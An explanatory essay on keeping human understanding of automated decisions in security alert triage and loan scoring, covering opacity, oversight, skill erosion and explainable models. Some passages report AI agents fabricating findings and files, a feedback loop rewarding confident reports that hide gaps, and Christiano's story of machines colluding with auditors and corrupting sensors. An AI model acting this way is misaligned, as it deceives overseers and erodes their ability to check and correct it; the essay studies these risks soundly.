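# Keeping human understanding of automated security and business decisions

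## Automated security and business decisions, and what it means to understand them

An automated decision is a choice with practical effects that software makes, or that a person makes by accepting the software's output. Organisations use them to close security alerts, disconnect suspect computers from the network, score loans, screen job applicants, place trades and keep accounts. The people accountable for the results usually did not build the software and often see only a verdict and a button to accept it. Researchers, regulators and practitioners disagree about how much those people need to understand, and about whether automation itself reduces their understanding.

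This section uses two ordinary workflows, one in computer security and one in lending, to introduce the terms. The laptop and the loan applicant are invented, but the security products and the university team are real.

### From an alert to an isolated laptop

Large organisations commonly run a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches their systems for attacks and responds to them. Much of its work is triage, which means sorting alerts into those to close, investigate or act on. Suppose a laptop in an accounts department contacts an internet address that researchers have linked to malware.

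The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes in detail the two kinds of software used under fixed rules. A SIEM (security information and event management platform) collects the activity logs of laptops, servers and firewalls, compares them with a baseline of normal activity and a set of rules, and raises an alert when something matches. A SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response platform) then runs a "playbook", a list of actions that staff have set in advance for that type of event. Here the playbook isolates the laptop if the address is on the list of known malicious servers and the laptop is not on the list of machines that must stay connected. In Microsoft's product, isolation cuts the device off from the network but keeps its link to the security service (Artzi, 2023, *Announcing device isolation support for Linux*).

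People made most of the choices here before the alert existed. They picked the logs to collect, wrote the rule and agreed that a match justifies isolation. When the alert fires, the analyst on shift sees the name of the rule, the laptop, the time, the matching address and a record that the playbook ran. The analyst then only has to decide whether to keep the laptop isolated or release it. That decision still matters because, as the Australian guidance warns, a badly configured playbook can mistake normal behaviour for an attack and interrupt the organisation's services. The fault is usually easy to trace, though. In TechRadar's *Trust and judgement*, an executive of the security-software company Splunk attributes most failures of scripted automation to a misfiring rule, a wrong setting or a missing data source.

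An AI agent, which uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions with tools, handles the same alert differently. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built such an agent during fourteen months of fieldwork in a university's SOC, where two of the researchers worked shifts as analysts. For a typical alert, the agent looks up the reputation of the outside address, searches the logs for the internal address that contacted it, finds which device held that internal address at the time, and traces the device to its owner. Each query depends on what the last one returned. The agent then drafts a report that ends with a verdict and a recommended action.

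The agent's permissions determine what happens to the laptop next. The university's agent could only read data, so an analyst closed every ticket. Microsoft says an agent it sells closes alerts that it classifies as false alarms and leaves the rest open for an analyst, with a written reason and a view of its steps. That agent handles email, cloud and identity alerts but does not isolate laptops. Sasha Slankamenac of the consultancy Dariel argues in IT-Online that an agent should be free to isolate a single laptop within seconds when the evidence is clear, because staff can easily undo the step. He would require approval for actions that are harder to reverse and bar the agent from some actions entirely.

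An analyst who supervises an agent therefore reads an argument, whereas an analyst working with fixed rules read a rule match. Analysts often use the agent's work without accepting its conclusions. Banstola and colleagues compared the agent's drafts with the reports analysts filed on 108 tickets. The analysts kept some or all of the draft's text on 98 tickets, but they reached the same verdict as the agent on only 72 and deleted its recommended action on 34. These analysts were experienced and chose which tickets to give the agent, so the figures may not apply to a team that has to use one.

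*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a demonstration in which fixed rules and an agent triaged the same six artificial alerts. The rules missed a quarter of the alerts that needed escalation, and the agent missed none. Six alerts are far too few to show which method is better.

### From a loan application to a refusal

A woman applies for a bank loan by filling in a form with her income, rent, job and years at her address. The bank's software adds her record of debts and missed payments from a credit bureau before anyone at the bank looks at her application.

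A model that its developers fitted to the records of past borrowers then turns the data into a score, which for this applicant is a 13 per cent chance of default. The decision also depends on a cut-off, which the bank's risk team set some months ago. If a repaid loan of this size earns the bank 600 and a default costs it 5,400, lending pays on average only when the chance of default, *p*, is below 10 per cent, because 600 × (1 − *p*) must be greater than 5,400 × *p*. At 13 per cent the bank expects to lose 180 on the loan (0.87 × 600 − 0.13 × 5,400), and the software marks the application "decline".

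A loan officer now sees the applicant's name, the score, the word "decline" and perhaps a standard reason such as "high debt relative to income". Depending on the bank, the officer may be able to override the result or may only send the applicant the letter. The most consequential human choice in the process was the 10 per cent cut-off, which was set by people who didn't know of her.

### Four things a person may understand

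It is easy to say that the analyst or the loan officer should "understand the system". The phrase covers at least four things:

- the system's purpose and limits: what it is for, and where it stops working;
- the reason for one decision: why this laptop, why this applicant;
- the mechanism: how the system works inside;
- the task itself, well enough to do it or judge it without the machine.

A person can have one of these and lack another. The engineer who wrote the rule that caught the laptop knows the mechanism completely. But suppose her organisation is like one the Australian Cyber Security Centre gives as an example, which collects logs from only ten of its twelve Active Directory servers, the machines that control user accounts and logins. Her rules will work as written but never catch anything on the other two. If nobody has told her those logs are missing, she understands the mechanism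 but not the limits.

A person can know the reason for a decision without knowing whether the reason is good. One of the university's alerts concerned a Windows computer that had contacted a harmless public service for looking up one's own internet address. Some password-stealing malware also uses such services, and the alert included a link to a page about one such program as background. The agent's draft treated that program as if it were on the computer, although the agent's own search had found no sign of it there. The draft made clear why the agent had reached the verdict "malicious", but the analyst needed knowledge of the task, in this case what the link was for, to see that the verdict was wrong.

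The same team's records contain the opposite case. The agent marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of these as harmless. Fifteen of those had the same cause, a tunnel set up through the internet company Cloudflare to make someone's own machine reachable from outside. Students on a university network do this all the time, though it would look odd in many companies. Banstola and colleagues remark that the analysts knew this, but none of the tools the agent could call provided that information. The analysts did not need to know how a language model works to get these alerts right.

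Understanding of lending decisions divides up in the same way. The developer of the credit model may be able to explain every step of its calculation without ever having assessed a borrower. An experienced loan officer can read a fruit picker's bank statements and judge whether she will manage the repayments, without knowing why the model arrived at 13 per cent. A junior colleague who is given the reason "short time in current job" knows why the bank refused her. But he may not know that the developers fitted the model to people with permanent jobs, so its estimates for seasonal workers deserve little trust.

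The kind of understanding someone needs depends on what they have to do. Someone releasing a laptop needs to know the reason for the decision and understand the task. Someone deciding whether to buy the system needs to know its limits, and someone repairing it needs to know how it works. A comprehensibility requirement, meaning a rule that an organisation may use a system only if named people can understand specified things about it, must state which kind of understanding it requires.

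### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque when the people responsible for it cannot find out or follow the reasons for its decisions. Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper, which later authors still use as their starting point, distinguished three sources of opacity in systems that learn from data.

One is secrecy, where a company or state hides how the system works to protect itself or its property. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives the example of COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It is a fairly simple statistical model that any reviewer with statistical training could assess, but its maker treats the method as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court therefore had to rule on its use in sentencing without being able to verify it. The court allowed it, with written warnings and on condition that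 the score did not determine the sentence. Disclosure would remove this kind of opacity, but *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) points out that companies and governments have clear interests in preventing it.

Another source of opacity is a lack of technical knowledge. Reading code is a specialist skill, as *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) notes in its summary of Burrell. The playbook that isolated the laptop is clear to the engineer but not to the finance director whose clerk can no longer pay suppliers. *The Tyranny of Data?* suggests better education and independent experts as remedies.

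Burrell's remaining source of opacity is the scale and form of learned models. Training adjusts a very large number of internal values until the outputs fit past data, and none of those values need correspond to anything a person would call a reason. In the credit model, a recent change of job might raise the estimated risk for one applicant and lower it for another, depending on twenty other facts about them. Burrell, as quoted in *Data over dialogue* (2025), describes a mismatch between this kind of mathematics and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Even if the bank published every value in the model and hired only statisticians as loan officers, they would still struggle to explain why the answer was 13 per cent and not 9. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds an intermediate case, in which experts could in principle follow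 a model but in practice face too many connections to examine.

This last kind of opacity is partly a choice. The organisation picks the algorithm, as *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) observes, and it could often pick an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. An organisation that doesn't want to answer for its decisions has a motive to pick an opaque model instead. Human decisions can be just as opaque, as *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) points out. For example, a loan officer who refuses someone on a hunch may not be able to explain why.

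Agents add a fourth source, volume. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what a supervisor would have to follow: the agent's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it picks, the inputs it gives them, its exchanges with other components and the content it produces. All of it arrives faster than anyone can properly review it. Even if the agent's owner hides nothing and every line is in plain English, an analyst could read the whole record for the accounts laptop, and perhaps for a few more alerts that day, but not for every alert on the shift.

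People miss things in such records. In user studies of an agent that operates a computer, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that participants who checked a long display of its steps overlooked small errors with large effects. At the university, the agent once reported a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. It looked like a real finding, and the analyst discovered it was made up only by asking where it came from. Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence that an agent's written reasoning does not always reflect what drove its actions, so even a complete record may mislead.

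### Oversight and how it weakens

Human oversight means people monitoring an automated system with the power to correct, override or stop it. It has two basic forms. With a human in the loop, a person approves each decision, as the university's analysts did when they closed each ticket. (Mitchell and colleagues use the phrase more broadly, to include people who label data or give feedback.) With a human on the loop, the system acts and a person monitors it and steps in when needed. Microsoft's automatic isolation of computers appears to be of this second type. According to VPN Central's *Microsoft Defender can now automatically isolate compromised devices during active attacks*, the isolation lasts for a limited time, and staff can end it sooner once they have investigated. Similarly, a bank can have an officer sign every refusal, or have a manager watch the weekly refusal rates and intervene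 when they jump.

Both arrangements have drawbacks. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists real-time monitoring and the power to override among the requirements of meaningful oversight, but expresses doubt that people can do either when agents work at superhuman speed. Requiring approval of every step removes much of the benefit of using an agent. Many SOCs will mix the two. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes schemes that let routine tasks run unattended and leave critical ones to a person, and concludes that the evidence does not yet support full autonomy for security-critical decisions.

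Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is hard to detect from outside. If a loan officer agrees with the model in 99 cases out of 100, the officer may have stopped reading the files, or the model may be right that often. A manager cannot tell which from the agreement rate alone.

Skill erosion is the loss of the ability to do or judge a task after a machine has taken it over. It weakens the last of the four kinds of understanding, whereas automation bias can affect even a fully competent person who is busy. The two may well reinforce each other, because someone who can no longer assess a borrower can do little except accept the score. Relying on a machine is not proof of either. Towards the end of the university study, one analyst told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", referring to the agent. The remark shows a habit,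 but the study did not test whether the analyst could still work without the agent.

One view is that automation erodes the understanding its supervisors need, so organisations should keep that understanding above a minimum, which one proposal calls the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. This view depends on whether staff who work with such systems do come to understand less. A second view is that people can supervise automated decisions if they can read the model or get a usable explanation, which raises the question of whether people who see a reason catch more of the machine's mistakes. A third view is that organisations should judge automation by its results and speed, because there are too many alerts and attacks are too fast for people to approve each response. Its supporters have to show that good results are enough when nobody can say how the system produced them.

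## The case that automation erodes the understanding its supervisors need

The worry that automation leaves its supervisors unable to supervise is decades older than language models. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, dealt with industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where computers handled routine control and people stood by in case something went wrong. Recent critics of AI agents still start from her argument.

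### Practice and the rare hard case

Bainbridge's argument has three premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify. People keep whatever is left, which is mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails.
2. People keep skill and knowledge current by using them, and routine work is where they used them.
3. When someone has to take over, something has usually gone wrong already, so the task is harder than normal.

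Automation therefore leaves people the hardest part of the work and removes the practice that prepared them for it. Microsoft's triage agent divides the work in much this way, since analysts get only the alerts it has not closed.

The evidence about practice came from plant operators. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly in a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so a veteran who has only monitored for a long time may control the plant like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice, because operators learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. They also need a picture of the plant's current state. Operators of manually controlled plants might arrive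 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture, but someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm must act without it.

Monitoring is hard even when the supervisor doesn't have to take over. Vigilance research had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore rely on automatic alarms, but somebody still has to notice when an alarm fails. Bainbridge called checking the computer's decisions "an impossible task". If the computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Yet the owners may have installed it because human judgement wasn't good enough for the job, which leaves it unclear what the person should judge by.

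She also reported a concern that the people then monitoring automated plants were former manual operators "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. If so, a system's early success is weak evidence of how well people will supervise it in ten years. The university analysts who corrected their agent's verdicts were experienced, and a recruit who learns the job with the agent already in place may not catch the same errors.

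This argument applies to alerts and loans by analogy, and some of Bainbridge's evidence was mixed. In one study she cites, pilots reported planning less deeply with the autopilot on when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. She also allowed that operators who face frequent alarms get plenty of practice. A busy SOC running on fixed rules probably gives its analysts that practice, and an agent that closes most of the alerts would take it away. On this argument, the problem grows as automation improves, which is why Bainbridge thought the most successful systems might need the most spending on operator training.

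### Rules and code that nobody in the firm wrote

Bainbridge's operators lose knowledge they once had, but a firm can also fail to acquire the knowledge at all. This part of the argument draws on *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985), which argues that the main product of programming is the understanding that programmers build up, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. Naur, a computer scientist at Copenhagen University, called this understanding a "theory", using the word in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

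His main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. One group of programmers had written a good one, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group was highly motivated and had the full annotated code, written discussions of the design and personal advice from the first group. In several major cases they still proposed patches that would have wrecked the design, although the documentation discussed at length the facilities they should have used. The first group saw the problem instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the compiler without that advice. After about ten years its original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

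Naur thought that programmers know three things their documents cannot fully convey: which part of the world each part of the program corresponds to, why each part is as it is, and how to change the program when the world changes. Changing a program well depends on seeing how a new demand resembles what the program already does. People recognise such similarities the way they recognise a face or a tune, without criteria they could write down. He therefore called a program dead once the team that understood it had broken up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, and people notice the loss only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur wrote that rebuilding that understanding from documentation alone is "strictly impossible", and that a new team would usually do better to start afresh.

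"Strictly impossible" is a stronger claim than his evidence supports. He had two cases, from his own experience or from people directly involved, and no controlled comparison. The argument about automation needs only the weaker claim that documents leave out much of what people need to change a system safely.

At a hypothetical bank, a language model writes and maintains the lending rules. Staff describe what they want, run tests and approve the result. One rule sends applicants with two sources of income to a slower check, except in one region, and it passes every test. The bank then buys a lender in a different region and has to decide whether the exception should cover the new customers. To decide, staff need to know what fact about borrowers the exception reflects and whether it also holds for the new customers. The newcomers in Naur's example could ask the original authors, but no person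 ever held the theory of the bank's program, so it was dead in Naur's sense from the start.

That may be too bleak, since the staff know what they asked for and can question the model about the exception. Its answer may well be right, but like the newcomers reading the compiler's documentation, they would lack the background to see whether it fits the rest of the system. People can also build a theory of code they did not write by working on it, testing it and arguing about it, but this takes time, and the staff probably had a machine write the rules to save time.

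### How much understanding is enough

Neither Bainbridge nor Naur said how much a supervisor has to know. *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) proposes an answer. It starts from what it calls the Capability–Comprehension Gap, in which the work people produce with AI improves while their own understanding of it deteriorates. When a system delivers a finished result, the user only checks whether it is plausible instead of working through the problem. Fluent wording encourages people to stop checking once an answer sounds right. The workflow also loses intermediate steps where someone might have questioned an assumption. Lin and colleagues blame the design of the work for this, not lazy workers.

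Their Cognitive Integrity Threshold is the minimum understanding that a person in a given role must keep for oversight to mean anything. Below it, the person can still approve things but can't govern them. It consists of three capacities, which the accounts laptop can illustrate:

- **Verification** is the ability to find unsupported steps and contradictions in the output. The analyst notices that no search result backs the agent's claim of malware.
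- **Reconstruction** is the ability to rebuild the reasoning without the system and under time pressure. The analyst can trace the suspicious address to a device and its owner, and say which assumption failed.
- **Boundary awareness** is the ability to recognise when evidence is missing or the risk is too uncertain, and to stop or escalate. The analyst realises that two servers send no logs.

Strength in one capacity does not make up for weakness in another. (The paper's abstract gives a different list, which keeps verification but replaces the other two with interface design and institutional support. Those are ways of preserving understanding, so the list of capacities is the more useful definition.)

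Lin and colleagues distinguish the threshold from three older ideas. Automation bias concerns how people behave when they make a decision. A loan officer may accept the model's score out of haste and still be able to assess the borrower, while a colleague who often disagrees with the model may be slowly losing that ability. Complacency means reduced vigilance, but even an alert officer who senses that the scores are wrong may be unable to work out why. Lin and colleagues use deskilling to mean losing the ability to do the task by hand, and the threshold requires less than that ability. A software developer may forget a language's syntax as long as she can still reason about what must always hold true in the program and how it might fail.

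Lin and colleagues go further and claim that oversight often collapses at a threshold instead of declining steadily. They argue that in normal operation the AI makes up for whatever its users no longer understand, so performance looks stable until something unusual happens and the users cannot work out what failed. They offer no data of their own for this. Their graph of understanding falling through the threshold is an illustration that is not based on measurements, and in their research agenda they call for studies of which abilities decline under which kinds of automation.

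Their reasoning does show that an organisation may *discover* the loss suddenly. It doesn't show that the ability itself disappears suddenly. A gradual loss can still have steep effects. Suppose that handling an unusual case takes five correct judgements in a row, and that an analyst gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of success is then *p*⁵:

| Chance of getting each judgement right | Chance of handling the whole case |
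|---|---|
| 95% | 77% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 60% | 8% |

A moderate decline in each judgement more than halves the success rate, but the rate falls gradually, without a sudden drop. A deadline can cause a sudden drop in a single incident, for example if an out-of-practice analyst needs forty minutes and the attacker needs thirty. Over many incidents with different deadlines, these drops average out to a gradual decline.

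If there is a real threshold, researchers could in principle find it and employers could test staff against it. If there is only a slope, any minimum is a policy choice about acceptable risk, much like the bank's 10 per cent cut-off. A minimum could be worth having in either case, but on a slope, being just above it would not mean that staff are safe.

### Approvals that train the agent

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an AI agent erodes the skills it requires. Users have to pursue a task, judge the agent's steps and foresee their consequences while answering repeated requests for permission. They tire of the requests and stop reading closely. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. The less they work on the code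 themselves, the less able they are to notice when a shortcut has failed. Mitchell and colleagues base their claim that skills decline on other people's experiments and users' own accounts.

They also describe a danger that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and often evaluate agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users reject their work. Suppose an agent can write two drafts of its report on the laptop alert. The first says that the agent could not establish which device held the address for part of the afternoon. The second omits this gap and gives a confident verdict. An attentive analyst prefers the first draft, but a tired one approves the second faster. If the developer counts approvals as successes and trains on them, the next version of the agent will write more drafts like the second. Because these are harder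 to question, the analyst checks even less, and the approvals become an even worse guide for training.

This can happen unintentionally if developers reward approval when they want correct work that someone has examined. An agent trained this way would drift towards whatever its overseers let through, whereas a plant's control system did not change as its operators got out of practice. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents in one recent study concealed failures, for instance by fabricating files. They worry that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could confine its faults to that work.

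They call the loop "potential" and do not document a deployed system that has gone through it. The loop also depends on how developers use the data. A developer who checks a sample of approvals against independent reviews, or who doesn't train on approvals at all, would weaken or break the loop.

### Many firms at once

The problems described so far could all arise inside one organisation that managed its staff badly. A further argument is that understanding can also be lost across an economy when individual firms make sensible decisions. A bank pays every year to keep its loan officers practised at judging applications, so that somebody will notice if the lending model goes wrong. The model rarely does, and part of the benefit goes to depositors and other banks. A rival that stops paying for this practice can lend more cheaply.

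Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect this kind of pressure throughout the economy. As AI decisions become better and faster, companies that insist on strict human oversight will fall behind those that hand over control. The loss of skill may begin before the software can do the work. If people expect software to take over credit assessment, banks have less reason to train assessors and students have less reason to learn the work. The shortage of assessors then makes automation more necessary. At the extreme, Kulveit and colleagues foresee markets too fast and complex for people to make informed decisions in, and laws that citizens cannot follow without AI help.

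The AI researcher Paul Christiano had earlier told a similar story as fiction. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021), machines design factories, invest money and run defences. People understand what is happening at first, but later they can't evaluate a factory design or an investment argument, so they judge systems by results. Some of the results turn out to be false. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a fraud, and a factory colludes with the auditors who value its output. People respond by penalising frauds that come to light later, adding sensors and auditing the auditors. Each fix works, but machines also build the sensors and carry out the audits, and eventually nobody can tell whether a factory makes consumer goods or weapons without asking another machine. Many people are frightened by then, but no country can stop alone without falling behind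 militarily. In the end the machines corrupt the sensors and every report still looks perfect. "Outer" in the title means the fault lies in the goal people trained the machines towards, which was in effect that nobody should ever observe a problem.

In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agrees that firms today often have to understand their own business to deploy AI, but he expects that people will automate the work of understanding a domain too.

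These are forecasts, and the society-wide case is much more speculative than Bainbridge's. Christiano said his story assumed a harder technical problem, a more competent society and a worse outcome than he expected, and put it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each. He set it over roughly three years, which he thought a little fast, and considered a slower version much less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the account by Kulveit and colleagues contains only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also resist, as when workers organise, the public changes its mind about a technology, or conflicts change how it develops. One could add that a bank failure nobody could explain would probably lead regulators to demand staff who can explain the next one. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate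 resistance, but answer that companies which profit from automation will use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. That explains why resistance might fail, but Jedlička is right that it doesn't justify leaving resistance out of the forecast. A reader can reject the scenario and still accept that a particular SOC is losing people who can question its agent.

### The objection from obsolete skills

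One view is that worrying about analysts who can't trace an address by hand is nostalgia, because societies have always let obsolete skills go. Few office workers can do long division quickly, for example, and few people think accounts are less reliable as a result.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss the calculator, which automated arithmetic but still required a person to understand which sum to do and what the answer meant. AI systems increasingly do that part as well. Mitchell and colleagues answer a related claim, that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns results for its user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that its user has to authorise. Lin and colleagues accept much of the objection, since their threshold protects only the understanding that oversight requires.

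The objection is strongest where no person needs to take over. Bainbridge herself thought that if shutting down a plant is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she opposed building the plant. A supervisor's skill makes no difference in those few seconds. By the same reasoning, a firm whose software isolates a laptop for ten minutes and then reconnects it may not need an analyst who could have made that decision.

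A skill is obsolete when nobody needs it to do the work, to judge it or to fix it when it goes wrong. Calculating loan repayments by hand is obsolete in this sense, because anyone can check the figure with another calculator. But as long as a bank relies on its loan officers to catch the cases its model gets wrong, they still need to know how to read a seasonal worker's bank statements.

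## The case for decisions people can read or have explained

Even a loan officer who has kept all her skills can't tell from a bare "13 per cent, decline" whether the model has gone wrong. She needs to know what the figure is based on. The bank could use an interpretable model, so that she can read how it reached the decision. Or it could keep an opaque model and give her a post-hoc explanation, an account of the decision that the model or a separate method produces afterwards.

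### Why an explanation must be wrong somewhere

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for interpretable models. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". If an explanation matched everything a bank's model computes, the bank could use the explanation instead of the model. Any simpler explanation must differ from the model somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it misdescribes the model's decision for one applicant in ten.

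The bank could find those applicants by running both models and comparing the outputs. Rudin's more important point is that two models can produce the same output for different reasons. Her example is COMPAS, the secret program for scoring defendants. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a model like ProPublica's can use race to reproduce scores that COMPAS computed from age and record. She thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through these correlations.

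Rudin also has practical complaints. An official who has information the model lacks can't tell how far to adjust an opaque score. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, for instance, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 answers about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of forms contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), and nobody can easily see which errors matter.

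In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) extends the argument to large neural networks. He imagines a mortgage model that uses a hundred facts about each applicant. Listing all hundred with their weights would help nobody, while naming the top two leaves out 98 that also counted. He supports this with a result from information theory that no method can shorten every description without losing something, because there are fewer short descriptions than long ones. This proves that some decisions have no shorter exact account, but not that a particular loan refusal is one of them. People also rarely need an exact account, and how much the missing part matters depends on who is asking and what they want to do.

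### One refusal, read and explained

The applicant whom the invented bank refused spends 38 per cent of her income on debt repayments. She has missed no payments in the past year, started her current job eight months ago and has lived at her address for five years. Suppose the bank scores her with a points card:

| Fact about the applicant | Points on the card | Her points |
|---|---|---|
| Debt repayments above 35% of income | 2 | 2 |
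| A missed payment in the past 12 months | 2 | 0 |
| Less than 12 months in current job | 1 | 1 |
| Less than 2 years at current address | 1 | 0 |

Each point doubles the odds of default. Totals of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points correspond to default risks of about 2, 4, 7, 13 and 23 per cent. With a 10 per cent cut-off, the bank refuses anyone with three or more points.

The applicant can check the sum and correct a wrong entry. She can see that four more months in her job would bring her down to two points and get her the loan. The loan officer can see that the card doesn't account for why someone's time in a job is short. If a fruit farm has just given the applicant a permanent post after six summers of seasonal work, the officer may decide that the job point doesn't fit her, and can see that dropping it lowers the risk from 13 to 7 per cent. An auditor can read the bank's whole policy in four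 lines, recompute every refusal and ask whether the address rule mostly affects recent migrants. The card doesn't show whether the points are right, so the auditor also needs the repayment records of past borrowers to check them.

Now suppose the 13 per cent comes from an opaque model. A feature-attribution method divides the score among the facts that went into it. One common version uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory. It starts with a typical applicant, swaps in this woman's facts one at a time, and averages the effect of each fact over every possible order. To keep the sum short, suppose only two facts move her score:

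| Debt repayments | Time in job | Model's default risk |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 6% |
| Hers | Typical | 8% |
| Typical | Hers | 7% |
| Hers | Hers | 13% |

Her debt adds 2 percentage points if it is counted first (6% to 8%) and 6 if it is counted second (7% to 13%), an average of 4. Her time in the job adds 1 if counted first and 5 if counted second, an average of 3. The explanation therefore reads "typical applicant 6, debt +4, time in job +3, total 13".

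The arithmetic is correct but easy to misread. The applicant might subtract the 3 and conclude that a longer job history would leave her at 10 per cent, which the bank would still refuse. The model would actually give her 8 per cent, and she would get the loan. Debt alone adds 2 points and the short job alone adds 1. The other 4 come from having both at once, and the method splits them equally between the two. The loan officer learns which facts to check, but not that the combination itself raises the model's estimate.

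A counterfactual explanation works differently. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define it as a statement that the model returned one score because certain facts had certain values, and would have returned another if those facts had been different and everything else the same. In their example, a bank refuses someone who earns £30,000 and would have lent to the same person on £45,000. They want such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time. None of these aims requires the bank to reveal how its model works. (Whether the law entitles anyone to such a statement is a separate matter.)

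For the woman in the example, the statement might be: "If you had been in your job for fourteen months, with everything else the same, we would have offered you the loan." The bank can check this by running the model on the changed application. If the result is an approval, the statement is true of the model, so Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong does not apply to it. The statement is still incomplete, because it covers only one change to one application.

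Rudin objects to counterfactuals on other grounds. It may be just as true that the woman would have got the loan with repayments at 31 per cent of her income. The most useful statement is the one she can act on most easily, but the bank doesn't know how hard each change would be for her, and she may misjudge it too. Wachter and colleagues partly anticipate this by recommending several counterfactuals that take into account what a person can change. The phrase "everything else the same" raises a harder problem. In six months her savings may have shrunk and the bank may have refitted its model, so a counterfactual that is true of today's model doesn't guarantee her a loan then.

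Counterfactuals also describe the model, not the world. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts people more if they are Capricorns. If a lending model had that flaw, a counterfactual would accurately show that a different birthday would have changed the result, and the applicant would have good grounds to complain. But she would learn this only if the bank chose to send her that counterfactual. An auditor with access to the model doesn't depend on the bank's choice and can run thousands of altered applications through it, changing only the birthday or only the postcode.

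Some explanations of opaque models are worse than either of these. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes notices that a person might receive about one credit score. One lists the customer's low credit use as a strength, and another lists having fewer than five open accounts as a sign of risk. Both could be true, since a customer could open more accounts and barely use them. But without the formula, the customer can't tell how much either step would help or whether opening an account would do harm.

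People may also accept an explanation because it sounds sensible. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a company whose software sorted customer complaints into a few hundred categories with close to 95 per cent accuracy. Experts who read explanations of the software's mistakes judged about 80 per cent of those from one method reasonable, against 40 per cent from an earlier method. These ratings measure how plausible the explanations were. Finding out whether the words an explanation picked out had caused the mistake would take a different test, such as changing those words and running the software again.

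### Does a readable model predict worse?

Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data, meaning tables whose columns have an obvious meaning, such as income or missed payments. This matters because if readable models made many more mistakes, a bank might reasonably accept imperfect explanations in return for fewer bad loans. Her hypothesis is that many different models usually fit a limited set of records about equally well, and that if this group is large and varied, it probably includes one that people can read. She also reports that when her team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent. Being able to read the results helped more, because the team could find and fix mistakes in the data.

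A public contest in 2018 was an early test of the claim for loans. The Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), which produces the main American consumer credit score, released about 10,000 anonymous applications for credit secured on homes, with 23 facts about each applicant. Entrants had to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years and explain their predictions. According to Rudin, the organisers told entrants to build an opaque model and explain it afterwards.

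Chen and colleagues, including Rudin, entered a readable model instead. It groups the facts into ten small scorecards, each of which estimates the risk, and then takes a weighted sum of the ten estimates. The team also constrained the model so that, for example, a longer credit history can never raise the predicted risk. On the same prepared data, their model was right 73.8 per cent of the time and XGBoost 73.2 per cent. XGBoost is a popular opaque method that combines many decision trees. The gap is much smaller than the variation between test runs, about two percentage points, so this is a tie. Their entry won the contest's Recognition Award.

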